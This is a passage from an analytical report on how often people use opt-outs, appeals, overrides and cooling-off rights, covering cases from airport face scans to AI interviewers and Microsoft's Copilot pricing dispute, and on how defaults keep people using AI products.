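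The most detailed account of what happens at the checkpoint is *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), from the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning organisation that wants the TSA to halt the programme. *Comply to Fly?* analyses 420 responses from travellers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. The League recruited them through its website, newsletters and social media, in a campaign that also told people about their right to refuse.

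Of the 411 people who answered the question, 237 (58 percent) said they had asked to opt out. This is not a reliable estimate for all passengers, because refusals at that rate would have caused queues long enough to be reported in the news. The survey is more useful as evidence of what happened to people after they asked.

Of those 237 travellers, 195 said they had succeeded, 29 said they had failed, and 13 could not tell. About one in eight therefore failed. People with a bad experience are more likely to fill in a survey like this, which would make the failure rate too high. But this group knew its rights unusually well, and travellers who had never heard of the right might give way more easily when an officer objected. Some respondents said an officer had told them it was too late. In 23 cases, travellers said officers had given them false information, including that the scan was compulsory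 or that refusing would put them on a list.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* adds that 67 percent of those who opted out reported verbal abuse, public shaming or what they perceived as additional scrutiny. This category is broad, and the reports of scrutiny rest on travellers' impressions. An officer might take longer over a document because the machine is no longer doing the comparison, and the traveller could mistake this for suspicion.

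Of the 174 people who did not ask to opt out, only 8 simply answered "no". Another 83 had not known that they could refuse, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance to speak, and 35 had felt uncomfortable about asking or feared the consequences. Hardly anyone in this sample stayed silent because they accepted the scan, but the respondents were especially interested in the subject. The share of ordinary passengers who don't mind must be much larger, though the survey can't show how much.

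Buolamwini and colleagues describe the survey's best-known figure, 99 percent, in two ways. In their summary, it is the share of travellers whom no officer had told about the opt-out. In their detailed results, it is the share whom no officer had asked for consent, with only 4 people reporting that an officer had. These differ because an officer could mention the right without asking for consent. Of the 420 travellers, 187 had seen a sign about the right, so neither version means that 99 percent were unaware of it. Only 109 said that they had received clear information about the programme.

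Official complaints suggest much less discontent. Between May 2023 and February 2024, the TSA received around 2,000 reports of all kinds every day and identified 97 complaints about facial recognition, or about one report in 6,000. But the TSA's complaint form had no category for facial recognition, according to a staff report that Buolamwini and colleagues cite from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The League collected 864 responses between 2023 and June 2025, without the TSA's resources.

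Industry polling, like the low number of complaints, suggests that few American travellers object to airport biometrics. Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics one thing most Americans agree on* describes a survey by the U.S. Travel Association, a trade body, and the polling company Ipsos. The survey found that 78 percent of American travellers supported the TSA's use of biometrics and only 4 percent were concerned about their privacy when flying. About nine in ten said they would be likely to support it if it cut the usual time at security by 5 to 15 minutes. The association's members gain from faster airports, and people are more likely to say yes when a question promises a shorter queue. But only a very bad question would produce 78 percent support from a mostly hostile public.

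The results of the poll and the League's survey are largely compatible because they covered different questions. A traveller can be glad of the scan without knowing that it is optional. Such a traveller cannot in practice use the right to refuse, though at present they would not use it anyway. Neither survey shows how many travellers would refuse if they knew they could and expected no trouble, which is the most important number here.

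The group that holds a right can also shrink. Customs and Border Protection runs a separate programme that scans faces at the national border. Nextgov's *Biometrics are now a 'bedrock' of traveler identification, CBP official says* (2026) reports that since 26 December 2025 all non-citizens have had to submit to biometric checks when they enter or leave the country, while American citizens can still ask for a manual check. A border opt-out rate calculated over all travellers would now include millions of people who have no right to refuse.

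### AI training, medical notes and automated decisions

There is little public evidence on how often people use most other AI opt-outs. In spring 2025, Meta told its European users that it would train AI on their public posts unless they objected through an online form. This should have been the best natural test of an AI opt-out so far, because hundreds of millions of people received the right at about the same time, but Meta has not published how many objected. The privacy group noyb, which was threatening to sue Meta, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany and reported that only 7 percent wanted Meta to use their data for AI. The survey doesn't show how many of those who didn't want this went on to object, and some may have disliked the idea too mildly to think it worth filling in a form.

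Doctors increasingly use AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. Clinics usually ask the patient's permission first, so they know when someone refuses, but health systems rarely report refusals. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence et al., 2025), about four in five people said they would agree after a brief description, compared with a little over half after a fuller explanation of the AI's features and how the company stored the data. The study was small, took place at one health system in New York, and recorded what people said they would do. But the size of the gap suggests that a clinic's refusal rate may depend as much on the length of the explanation as on the patients.

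No European authority appears to count requests under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's rule on solely automated decisions, but disputes are easier to find. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) reviews more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents from the rule's first years. That is very little litigation for a right that covers some 450 million people. It is a very poor measure of how often people use the right, though, because a lender that reconsiders a loan when a customer complains leaves no public record.

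### Appeals against health insurers

American health insurance has much better data. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's insurance for older people, often require their approval before a patient can have a treatment. They must report to the government how many requests they refuse and how many of those refusals patients or their doctors appeal. An appeal leads to human review.

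The health-policy organisation KFF analysed these reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*. Insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, and insurers partly or fully overturned 81.7 percent of those they reconsidered. About 370,000 appeals therefore changed about 300,000 decisions, while nobody appealed the other 2.8 million or so refusals.

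The right to appeal seems worth using, since four out of five appeals succeed. The refusals that went unchallenged may have been better justified, though, because doctors are likely to appeal the cases they expect to win. The figures also don't show how many of the refusals involved AI. Insurers do use algorithms in such decisions, which has led to lawsuits. In a 2023 complaint against UnitedHealth, the families of former patients alleged that the company used a tool called nH Predict to cut off nursing home care, knowing that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders would appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

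The 0.2 and 11.7 percent figures have different denominators. The first is the alleged share of policyholders with refused claims who appeal, and the second is the share of refused requests for treatment that are appealed. KFF found a rate closer to the lower figure for insurance plans sold through the government website HealthCare.gov, whose customers appealed fewer than 1 percent of refused claims in 2023. Insurers upheld 56 percent of the refusals they reconsidered. The formal right to appeal is much the same in both settings, but people use it more than ten times as often for refused requests as for refused claims. A claim usually arrives after treatment, when the dispute is about money, while a request for approval comes before it, when a patient is waiting and a doctor has a reason to help.

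### Officials who can overrule the system

Sometimes employees who work with an AI system can depart from its output. Staff at Poland's employment offices had a similar power over a profiling system used nationwide from 2014. The offices asked each unemployed person 24 questions in an interview, and software used the answers to sort people into three profiles. The profile determined what help they could get, and those in the third had the fewest options. The software was a simple scoring system that did not learn from data, but, as with many AI systems now, officials were free to disagree with its output.

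*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital-rights group Panoptykon, found that officials changed the profile assigned by the software in only 0.58 percent of cases, or about 1 in 170. Some officials may have recorded an answer differently because they thought the software was about to get someone wrong, and the count would not include those cases. But the figure is an unusually clear measure of how often employees used a power that the law gave them, because the offices had to record every change.

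Officials elsewhere have disagreed with software more often. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls to the child-protection hotline for risk, and the staff who take the calls decide which families to investigate. The staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University researchers cited by the Associated Press in 2022. The two figures measure slightly different things, since staff can disagree with a risk score without changing an official record, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between 0.6 percent and about 33 percent. Employees who have the final say may overrule software rarely or often, and the wording of the rule does not show which.

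The Polish figure also concerns a different kind of right from the Californian figures. Officials decided whether to override a profile, and the people affected had no part in the decision, so a low override rate can't show that those people were content.

### Job applicants who chose the AI

All of these rates come from situations in which the AI or the data use goes ahead unless somebody acts. Making people choose helps show what they prefer. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, did this in a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

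Seventy-eight percent of the applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI. This does not seem to have been a bad decision, since applicants whom the company assigned to the AI received 12 percent more job offers than those interviewed by people, and 17 percent more of them were still in the job after a month.

This is the best evidence that many people who do not refuse AI are happy with it. It comes from one recruiter and one kind of entry-level job, and applicants may have chosen the AI interviewer over a human one partly because it could talk at any hour. They also knew that a person would review the result. Applicants might choose quite differently if the AI also decided who got the job.

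In the same experiment, the refusal rate depended on what refusing involved. When the company asked applicants which interviewer they wanted, 22 percent chose the human over the AI. Among applicants assigned to the AI, only about 5 percent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine. Applicants were assigned to the groups at random, so roughly the same share of the second group would have preferred a human, and most of those people carried on with the AI. The 5 percent figure therefore understates the preference for a human by a factor of about four, although most applicants did not mind the AI.

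The table lists the rates from all these settings. Some are annual, some are running totals and others are shares of single decisions, so they are not directly comparable.

| Right or power | Population | Exercise rate | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know, delete or opt out of sale, California | Consumers of 137 firms in 2020 and 121 in 2021 | At most about 0.1% a year at roughly 80% of firms | Fair: firms had to report, but Corren had to estimate the number of consumers, and firms counted differently |
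| Keep health records out of research and planning, England | Patients of the health service | About 5% in total | Good: official count with a known population, though not about AI |
| Decline a TSA face scan | Passengers at US airports | No official rate; 237 of 411 survey respondents asked | Poor as a rate: Buolamwini and colleagues used a self-selected sample |
| Decline a face scan at Delta's Atlanta terminal | International passengers, 2018 | Under 2% | Weak: the airline's own claim |
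| Object to AI training on public posts | Meta's users in Europe | Unknown | No published count |
| Refuse AI note-taking | Patients at clinics | Unknown; about a fifth to almost half would refuse, depending on the explanation | Weak: stated intentions in one small study |
| Contest a decision under GDPR Article 22 | People in the EU | Unknown | No count of requests, only of disputes |
| Appeal a refusal of treatment, Medicare Advantage | 3.2 million refused requests, 2023 | 11.7%; 81.7% of appeals succeeded at least in part | Good: official data, but AI's share of the refusals is unknown |
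| Appeal a refused claim, HealthCare.gov plans | Refused claims, 2023 | Under 1% | Good: official data, with the same gap |
| Change an unemployed person's profile, Poland | Cases that employment officials handled | 0.58% | Good: administrative records, though for a simple scoring system |
| Depart from a risk score, Allegheny County | Calls to the child-protection hotline | About a third | Fair: researchers' finding, by way of a news report |
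| Choose a human interviewer | Job applicants whom a recruiter offered the choice | 22% | Good: large randomised experiment, but one employer and one type of job |

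## How far do defaults decide who stays with an AI product?

Most of the Philippine job applicants who would have preferred a human interviewer stayed with the AI when the recruiter assigned them to it. An AI product that a company has switched on stays on until somebody acts. The chance that people go back when they have good reason to, which is q in the option-value formula, therefore depends on what stops them from acting.

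### Why people keep a default

Effort is the most obvious reason people stay with a default. Leaving may mean searching through menus or making a long phone call, and a small nuisance can outweigh a small gain. Inattentive people never make that comparison, because they don't read the email about the new feature or notice the monthly charge. Others notice and decide to leave, but keep putting it off because they give today's effort too much weight relative to the later benefit, which economists call present bias.

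People may also read a default as advice. An employee whose firm installs an AI assistant on every laptop may assume that somebody has checked it and wants the staff to use it. Another influence is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. People usually judge gains and losses against their current situation. In the first weeks of AI adoption, that should favour the old way of working, since giving it up feels like the loss. After a year with the AI, going back may feel like the loss, even if neither option has changed.

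How much someone can lose by staying with a product depends on whether effort or inattention keeps them there. If they stay only because leaving takes effort, their loss is no greater than the burden of leaving. Inattention sets no such limit, because people can go on paying for years for something they would cancel immediately if they thought about it.

### The size of the effect

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results from studies that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, with 73,675 participants in total. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, this was about 27 percentage points, so an option that 40 percent of people would choose under opt-in would have about 67 percent uptake under opt-out.

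The results varied widely: 46 studies showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. Effects were larger for consumer decisions than for environmental ones, and larger where people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. The absence of unpublished failures doesn't seem to have inflated the average, since a standard correction for missing studies raised it to 0.80. An AI feature in a paid consumer product has several of the traits associated with a strong default, but the 27-point figure can't predict the effect for any particular product.

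Defaults also seem to matter less when people take time to think. *The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which the default's advantage was trivial or absent when people took longer to decide. A traveller facing an airport camera with a queue behind them has a few seconds, whereas a software subscriber has weeks, though the extra time helps only if they start thinking about the decision.

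Some of the best-known evidence for the effect of defaults comes from retirement saving, where estimates have since shrunk. Many American employers automatically enrol new staff in a savings plan, and some also raise each person's contribution every year unless they object. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared 62,430 employees who joined nine firms in the year after such policies were introduced with 55,937 who joined in the year before. The assumptions of the early studies imply that the policies raised saving by 2.6 percent of income, but the paper's fullest estimate is 0.6 percent.

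Part of the difference comes from the American job market, where people change employers often and cash out much of their savings when they do. Two other causes are more relevant to AI. Employees who had not been automatically enrolled still raised their contributions over time, so the default had more influence on when people saved than on whether they did. Many employees also opted out of the yearly increases once these took effect. Earlier research had put acceptance of the increases at about 85 percent, but it mostly counted objections made before the first one. In 21 plans that Choi and colleagues examined, 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Plans run by the investment company Vanguard kept about 60 percent of employees in the increases, perhaps because those employees were less aware of when they happened.

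So q can rise with time if something keeps reminding people what they lose under the default. A company that counts opt-outs in the weeks after it announces an AI feature will probably underestimate how many users will eventually opt out, because most have yet to experience the feature. But a smaller pay packet is an unusually good reminder, whereas someone whose complaint to an insurer now goes through AI triage may never notice any difference.

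### Staying without wanting to

An ordinary opt-out rate doesn't distinguish people who want a product from people who merely stayed. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, could separate the two groups because an electricity company in Sacramento, California, had offered the same new price plans to randomly chosen households in two ways. Both plans made electricity more expensive when summer demand was high and slightly cheaper the rest of the time. One charged 27 cents a kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on working days, about three times the basic rate. The other charged 75 cents during those hours, but only on twelve days each summer.

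The company invited some households to join a new plan. It mailed them two packets with prepaid reply cards, hung notices on their doors and phoned almost daily through April and May 2012. About 20 percent joined. It told other households that they would be on the plan unless they declined. The company had expected about half of them to leave, but over 95 percent stayed. Since the groups were alike, roughly one household in five wanted the plan enough to ask for it, and fewer than one in twenty disliked it enough to refuse. The rest, more than 70 percent, would have kept whichever plan the company gave them.

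About half of all households stood to pay more on the new plans unless they changed their habits. Yet how much a household stood to gain or lose was almost unrelated to whether it took part. Fowlie and colleagues conclude that inattention explains this much better than effort or postponement. People with more at stake should be more willing to make the effort, and the trial's enrolment deadline limited how long they could put off a decision.

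If households that would gain and households that would lose opted out at the same rate, only about 4 percent of the losers opted out at the start. That is a q of 0.04, close to the 0.05 at which adoption was a mistake for the imaginary benefits office. By the end of the second summer, about 11 percent of the households on the twelve-day plan had left, not counting those that had moved house, and a reminder before that summer prompted some of the departures. Both figures probably understate q where the losses are serious, because the sums here were small. Fowlie and colleagues argue that ignoring the decision was plausibly rational, and leaving a plan is not warranted if it takes more trouble than it saves.

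The passive households cut their electricity use when prices were high, by about half as much as the households that had asked to join. They had adapted to a plan they never chose and apparently never reconsidered. An employee could similarly rearrange the working day around an AI assistant, and each adjustment would make going back a little harder.

The figure for search engines is more encouraging. In spring 2024, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited American desktop users, 96 percent of whom did most of their searches on Google, and recorded their searches for two months. They offered one group of Google users $10 to make Microsoft's Bing their default for two days. Some 81 percent accepted, and the researchers then left them alone. These users were in quite a similar position to customers whom a company has moved to a new product,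 because they knew the old one well and could return to it by changing one setting. Bing still had 66 percent of their searches after a week and 46 percent after two months.

In an exit survey, 38 percent of people who had kept Bing said they preferred it, while 42 percent had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. If shares of searches are treated as shares of people, 54 in every 100 had gone back to Google and about 19 more would have liked to. About three-quarters of those who wanted to return had therefore done so within two months, a q of roughly 0.74. Allcott and colleagues' model gives a somewhat lower limit of 0.66, however long people had, because they estimate that 34 percent of users never pay attention to the choice.

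Both figures are more than ten times the initial figure for electricity. The participants had learned how to change the setting only two days before they needed to do it again, and each of their about 11 daily searches showed them which search engine they were using. A borrower whose bank has started using AI to assess loans has had no such practice and gets no daily reminder.

### Preferring the familiar product

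Allcott and colleagues required another group of users to choose a default search engine, then helped them set it. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users switched to Bing. By itself, this result would suggest that almost everyone using Google preferred it, and that a low exit rate mostly reflects contentment.

The experiment's paid trial complicates that reading. Some Google users accepted money to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of them kept it when they had to choose again with no payment at stake. Participants' ratings of Bing's overall quality had improved by more than half a standard deviation. Among those who kept Bing and answered the exit survey, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected. Most participants had never had a reason to try Bing before, although they had always been free to.

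Making people choose therefore deals with inattention but doesn't teach them what the alternative is like. How much this matters for AI depends on when people joined. Staff who did the job before the AI came have tried both ways of working. Someone who joins two years later knows only the AI, and may choose it freely and attentively with no idea what the work was like before. As newcomers replace those who were there before the AI, q could fall even though nobody has become less attentive.

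Staying with Google did most of these users little harm. Many people hardly cared which search engine they used, since an offer of $1 was enough to give Bing 31 percent of searches for two weeks. Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would be worth about $6 per person a year. They estimate that making Bing the default in every browser would cost people $73 each per year, because many who strongly prefer Google would never change back. A default does little harm when most users would have chosen the product anyway. An AI feature that most users dislike could do far more harm if users were equally inattentive.

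These estimates come from online survey takers, who were younger and better educated than Americans in general. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

### How long inattention lasts

People who miss their first chance to leave may notice later. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used American payment-card records from 2017 to 2021 to work out how long they take to notice. When a card expires or goes missing, its replacement has new details, and the customer usually has to enter them to keep a subscription going. For a short time, the default is reversed and doing nothing ends the subscription.

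The researchers followed subscribers to ten large services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. About 2 percent of a service's original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 percent in each of the two months around the replacement of their payment card. A new card does not change the service, so many of these people had presumably been paying for something they no longer valued.

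Einav and colleagues estimate from the size of the jump that a subscriber considers whether to cancel in only 18 percent of months, on average across the ten services. The estimates for individual services range from about 4.5 percent to about 50 percent. These are monthly values of q, so the share of subscribers who have considered cancelling at least once grows over time. The table shows how many dissatisfied subscribers would have noticed, and so cancelled, by a given date.

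| Chance of paying attention in a given month | Within 1 month | Within 6 months | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (least attentive service) | 5% | 24% | 42% | 67% |
| 18% (average) | 18% | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% (most attentive service) | 50% | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The calculation assumes that every subscriber to a service is equally likely to notice. If some never look, as the search-engine results suggest, the figures in the later columns are too high.

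At the average service, inattention delays most departures by a few months but prevents few. The delay costs a television subscriber a few monthly fees, and cancelling doesn't get harder over time. The benefits office is worse off because going back gets harder every year, and its right to reverse may be worthless by the time anyone reviews the decision.

Sellers also profit when customers delay cancelling. Inattention raised revenue from a given group of subscribers by an estimated 87 percent on average, and by 230 percent at the service that gained most. Subscribers to that service stayed for 14.2 months on average, but would have left after 3.9 if they had been attentive. Such a company has little commercial reason to remind customers that they can leave.

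Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more than the effort of cancelling, but their data can't separate the two. A version of their model with effort alone fits about as well for half of the services, and puts the average gain in revenue at 120 percent. Effort does stop some people. Jemal (2025), in *What the ACCC's case against Microsoft tells us about the hidden dangers*, cites research in which one in ten Australians said they had given up trying to cancel a subscription. In the card data, about a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more later came back, and some of those customers may have forgotten to enter the new card rather than chosen to leave.

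Some people foresee their own inertia. Einav and colleagues describe an experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer readers signed up when the subscription would renew automatically. But this caution helps only at sign-up, so it doesn't protect existing subscribers when a company changes the product they already pay for.

### Microsoft 365 and the "Classic" plans

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Australian Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. From each customer's next renewal, the annual price would rise from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Microsoft extended the change to other countries in January 2025, with different price rises. Existing subscribers who did not want Copilot could keep their old features at the old price by moving to a plan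 called "Classic".

Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plan from about 2.7 million people whose subscriptions renewed automatically. It sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court in October 2025. The case centres on one blog post and two emails, which the ACCC alleges gave subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. To find the Classic plan, a subscriber had to open the account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

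People who disliked the AI but depended on Word had to start cancelling their subscription before they could learn that a cheaper plan would let them keep Word without the AI. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, called cancelling "a decision many would not make lightly". The subscribers who most needed the software were therefore probably the least likely to find the cheaper plan. A subscriber could read both emails carefully and still not know that it existed.

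Microsoft first said it was reviewing the claim in detail, according to JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers*. In November 2025 it emailed Australian subscribers an apology, told them about the Classic plans, and offered to refund the price difference to those who switched by the end of the year.

Microsoft is nevertheless fighting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out its defence. Microsoft admits that neither the blog post nor the emails mentioned Classic. It calls the plan a "retention offer" for people who had already begun to cancel, and argues that the cancellation pages were the proper place for it. It also argues that software subscribers pay for a product that keeps changing, and that its emails pointed them to the page for managing their subscription.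 In January 2025 it published a support article and another blog post that did mention the Classic plans.

Maddocks expects the defence to struggle. Australian courts ask what overall impression an ordinary consumer would take from a message, and a later article elsewhere does not necessarily correct the impression left by a renewal notice. The argument about changing products explains why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why the emails left out a cheaper option. From January 2025 subscribers could also turn Copilot off, but they still needed the Classic plan to get the old price back.

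The court had not ruled on the regulator's case when Maddocks published its analysis on 20 July 2026. Later that year, the Federal Court decided a different dispute, *Peters v Microsoft*, in which a man claimed that Microsoft had misled him in three emails. *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* (Carolino, 2026) explains that he had been corresponding with a Microsoft manager and the company's customer support about his own "browser-security concept". The court dismissed his claim because he had no reasonable prospect of proving misleading conduct. The emails had nothing to do with Copilot or subscription prices, so the ruling is no guide to the regulator's case.

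Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation on 29 July 2026. Microsoft moved existing customers to more expensive plans at renewal unless they opted out, and the regulator is examining whether it made the cheaper alternative clear enough to them. A year of the Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026).

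The ACCC believes many Australians would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. The response to Microsoft's November email would be the best test of this, because the email told subscribers about Classic and offered a refund as a reason to act. Maddocks doesn't say how many switched. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because some people would be rejecting the AI and others only the price, and the count would leave out anyone who overlooked the email.

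The field studies suggest that the share of people who leave a default varies widely. About 4 percent of households left the twelve-day electricity plan at the start, after clear notice, while roughly three-quarters of the Google users who wanted to go back did so. Even if only a tenth of the 2.7 million subscribers would have moved to Classic, those 270,000 people together paid between A$11 million and A$13.5 million a year more than they needed to.

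The ACCC credits consumers with alerting it to the alleged conduct, particularly the few who had come across the cheaper Classic plan while cancelling. Its investigators also drew on Reddit discussions. If the court orders compensation, subscribers who never looked for the plan could benefit from those reports.

Even subscribers who know about Classic cannot count on keeping it. Microsoft has stopped offering the plan to new customers, and in its defence it describes Classic as a fixed product that will receive no further AI updates and that it will eventually discontinue. When the ACCC told subscribers how they might still switch, it warned that Microsoft entirely controlled the plans and their prices and could change them at any time.

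## Do cooling-off periods help people change their minds?

Microsoft's emails did not tell Australian subscribers that they could keep their old plan. In some other kinds of sale, the law gives buyers a *cooling-off period*, a few days in which they can cancel without giving a reason, usually at little or no cost. Sellers must tell buyers about this right.

Lawmakers designed cooling-off periods for doorstep selling, because customers at home cannot walk away from a salesman as they could in a shop, and some signed just to make him leave. Britain passed a cooling-off law in 1964, and Michigan followed a year later. In the early 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, gave people three days to cancel most purchases made at home.

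Congress had already created a similar right in 1968 for loans secured on a borrower's home. The House first voted to make lenders disclose the terms three days before the deal. House and Senate negotiators changed this to a right to cancel within three days after the deal. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, found no recorded reason for the change. Both versions gave borrowers three days to think, but a borrower who did nothing would have had no loan under the House's version and keeps the loan under the law Congress passed.

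### How often buyers cancel

In 2010, Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, nearly all home-improvement contractors. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of the 155, 35 percent said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said fewer than 1 percent did. Only 3 percent reported that at least 10 percent of their buyers cancelled.

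Buyers seemed more likely to cancel when sellers told them aloud that they could. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53 percent said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also mentioned the right in conversation. One seller who didn't mention it explained that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Even among the sellers who did, only 43 percent reported a cancellation rate of 1 percent or more.

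Sovern did not assign sellers to speak or stay silent, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Firm size could matter a good deal, because a contractor who has signed 50 contracts, each with a 1 percent chance of cancellation, has about a 60 percent chance of having had none cancelled. If the silent sellers were mostly small firms, size would explain some of the gap. The low response rate is another problem, since sellers who use high-pressure tactics are probably less willing to take part in a survey about cancellations. Some respondents may also have misremembered.

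The earlier studies that Sovern reviews found that customers used cooling-off periods just as rarely. In 1969, researchers at Yale examined a one-day cooling-off period in Connecticut, and only seven dealers could recall any customer using it. In one of two 1981 surveys for the FTC, none of the more than 1,400 consumers questioned had used the federal right to cancel, though many had recently bought something at home, at a sales party or at work. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 percent of contracts within three days.

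Ignorance of the right doesn't explain the 1981 result very well, because 80 percent of the buyers said they had heard about it before agreeing to the purchase. Few were unhappy, and about 82 percent did not receive the goods until the three days were over, so most had to decide whether to cancel something they had not yet used. Many companies had also let customers cancel before the rule existed, usually for longer than three days, so the legal right may have added little.

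Some people with a real grievance still missed the deadline to cancel. Michigan's consumer council told the FTC that it had received 68 complaints about doorstep sales in a year when the state already had a cooling-off law. The buyer had asked the seller to cancel within three business days in only seven of these cases.

### Where people do go back

Results from the Australian state of Victoria are quite different. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) reports a survey of 1,500 people. About 8 percent had cancelled a purchase within the legal period in the previous two years. About 43 percent had made a purchase that the law covered, so nearly one in five of those buyers had used the right. The true figure could be higher, because 19 percent of all respondents said they had cancelled something and the researchers counted only the cases that clearly fell under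 the law.

This rate counts people over two years, while the American figures count contracts, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Victorians had ten days to cancel most doorstep and telephone sales. Nearly 60 percent of those who cancelled had signed up with a new gas or electricity supplier. Such contracts are unusually easy to cancel because the old supplier wants the customer back and can often resume service. One woman rang her existing supplier a few days after signing with a rival, got a better offer, and cancelled. Of all those who cancelled, 92 percent said it cost them nothing.

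Hardly anyone in Victoria used the cooling-off right to cancel a contract to build a house, but for a different reason. The doubtful customers had already left before the cooling-off period began. Builders said that 20 to 25 percent of their customers changed their minds and withdrew during the three months or so of quotes, soil tests and drawings before the contract.

Shoppers also return many goods. Sovern cites an industry figure of 8.77 percent of American retail sales in 2012, which includes unwanted gifts and fraudulent returns. In the EU, people who buy online generally have 14 days to withdraw, and Santos Silva and García-Micó (2024) worry in *Cooling-Off Hot Deals* that some use this right too much. They describe shoppers who order several sizes of a garment, planning to return all but one, or who wear an outfit to a party and then claim a refund. Retailers encourage this by competing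 to offer free returns.

Shoppers and homeowners who have just signed for a new kitchen have similar rights to cancel, but shoppers find theirs much more useful. A shopper has the product before the deadline, has probably returned things before, and is no worse off without the product, while the homeowner has seen only drawings.

### Contracts that lapse unless the buyer confirms

A right to cancel may also lead people to buy things they would otherwise have refused. Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, argues that a cooling-off period gives sellers a reason to use techniques that still influence customers until it ends. For example, a seller can have customers fill in the agreement themselves, because people like to stay consistent with what they have written. This commitment and the trouble of cancelling then reinforce each other. Hoeppner predicts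 that too many people will sign and too few will cancel.

Hoeppner's argument is theoretical, but some Victorian sellers used the cooling-off right to close sales. A dating agent said it "definitely helps them commit". At one telecommunications company, 20 percent of customers cancelled when sales staff used the cooling-off period as a selling point. That fell to 5 percent after the company told staff to stop. The promise apparently brought in many reluctant customers, but a large share of them then cancelled, so the right protected some of the people it had helped to recruit.

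Hoeppner proposes reversing the default, so that the contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it. American consumer advocates drafted a similar model law in 1970, under which doorstep buyers would have had no obligation until they confirmed the purchase in writing. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison proposes a version in which buyers must contact the company between 24 and 48 hours after signing.

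Harrison and a colleague at Deakin University in Australia presented 759 consumers with cooling-off and opt-in arrangements in an online survey. People offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

The people behind the 30 percent figure may have wanted the product and needed a reminder, or they may have given in when the seller came back. Harrison evidently fears they gave in and would like to stop sellers from contacting buyers during the waiting period. The experiment is weak evidence of how often real customers cancel, since Victorians with money at stake cancelled fairly often.

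Requiring confirmation also means that some people who want the product will lose it because they never get round to confirming. If 60 of 100 buyers are glad they signed, 40 regret it, and only 30 percent of each group act, a contract that stands unless cancelled leaves 28 buyers bound to a purchase they regret. A contract that lapses unless confirmed leaves 42 of the satisfied buyers without the product. Those 42 can usually order again the next day, though, while the 28 may owe thousands of dollars. Requiring confirmation therefore makes most sense for expensive commitments that are easy to enter later.

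*Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) also finds that neither making buyers confirm after a wait nor letting them return the product is always better. It models a single seller and buyers who, when they are in the mood for a product, overestimate how much they will enjoy it later. If buyers must confirm after a wait, only those who are keen on both occasions will buy at a high price, so the seller may do better by cutting the price and selling to everyone. If buyers can return the product instead, they decide once they know what it is worth to them, so nobody keeps a product they regret. But the seller can charge those who keep it its full value to them.

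Consumers may gain from either rule, or from neither. The result for returns assumes that everyone who would benefit from returning the product does so, but the studies of defaults give good reason to doubt this.

### The EU's withdrawal button

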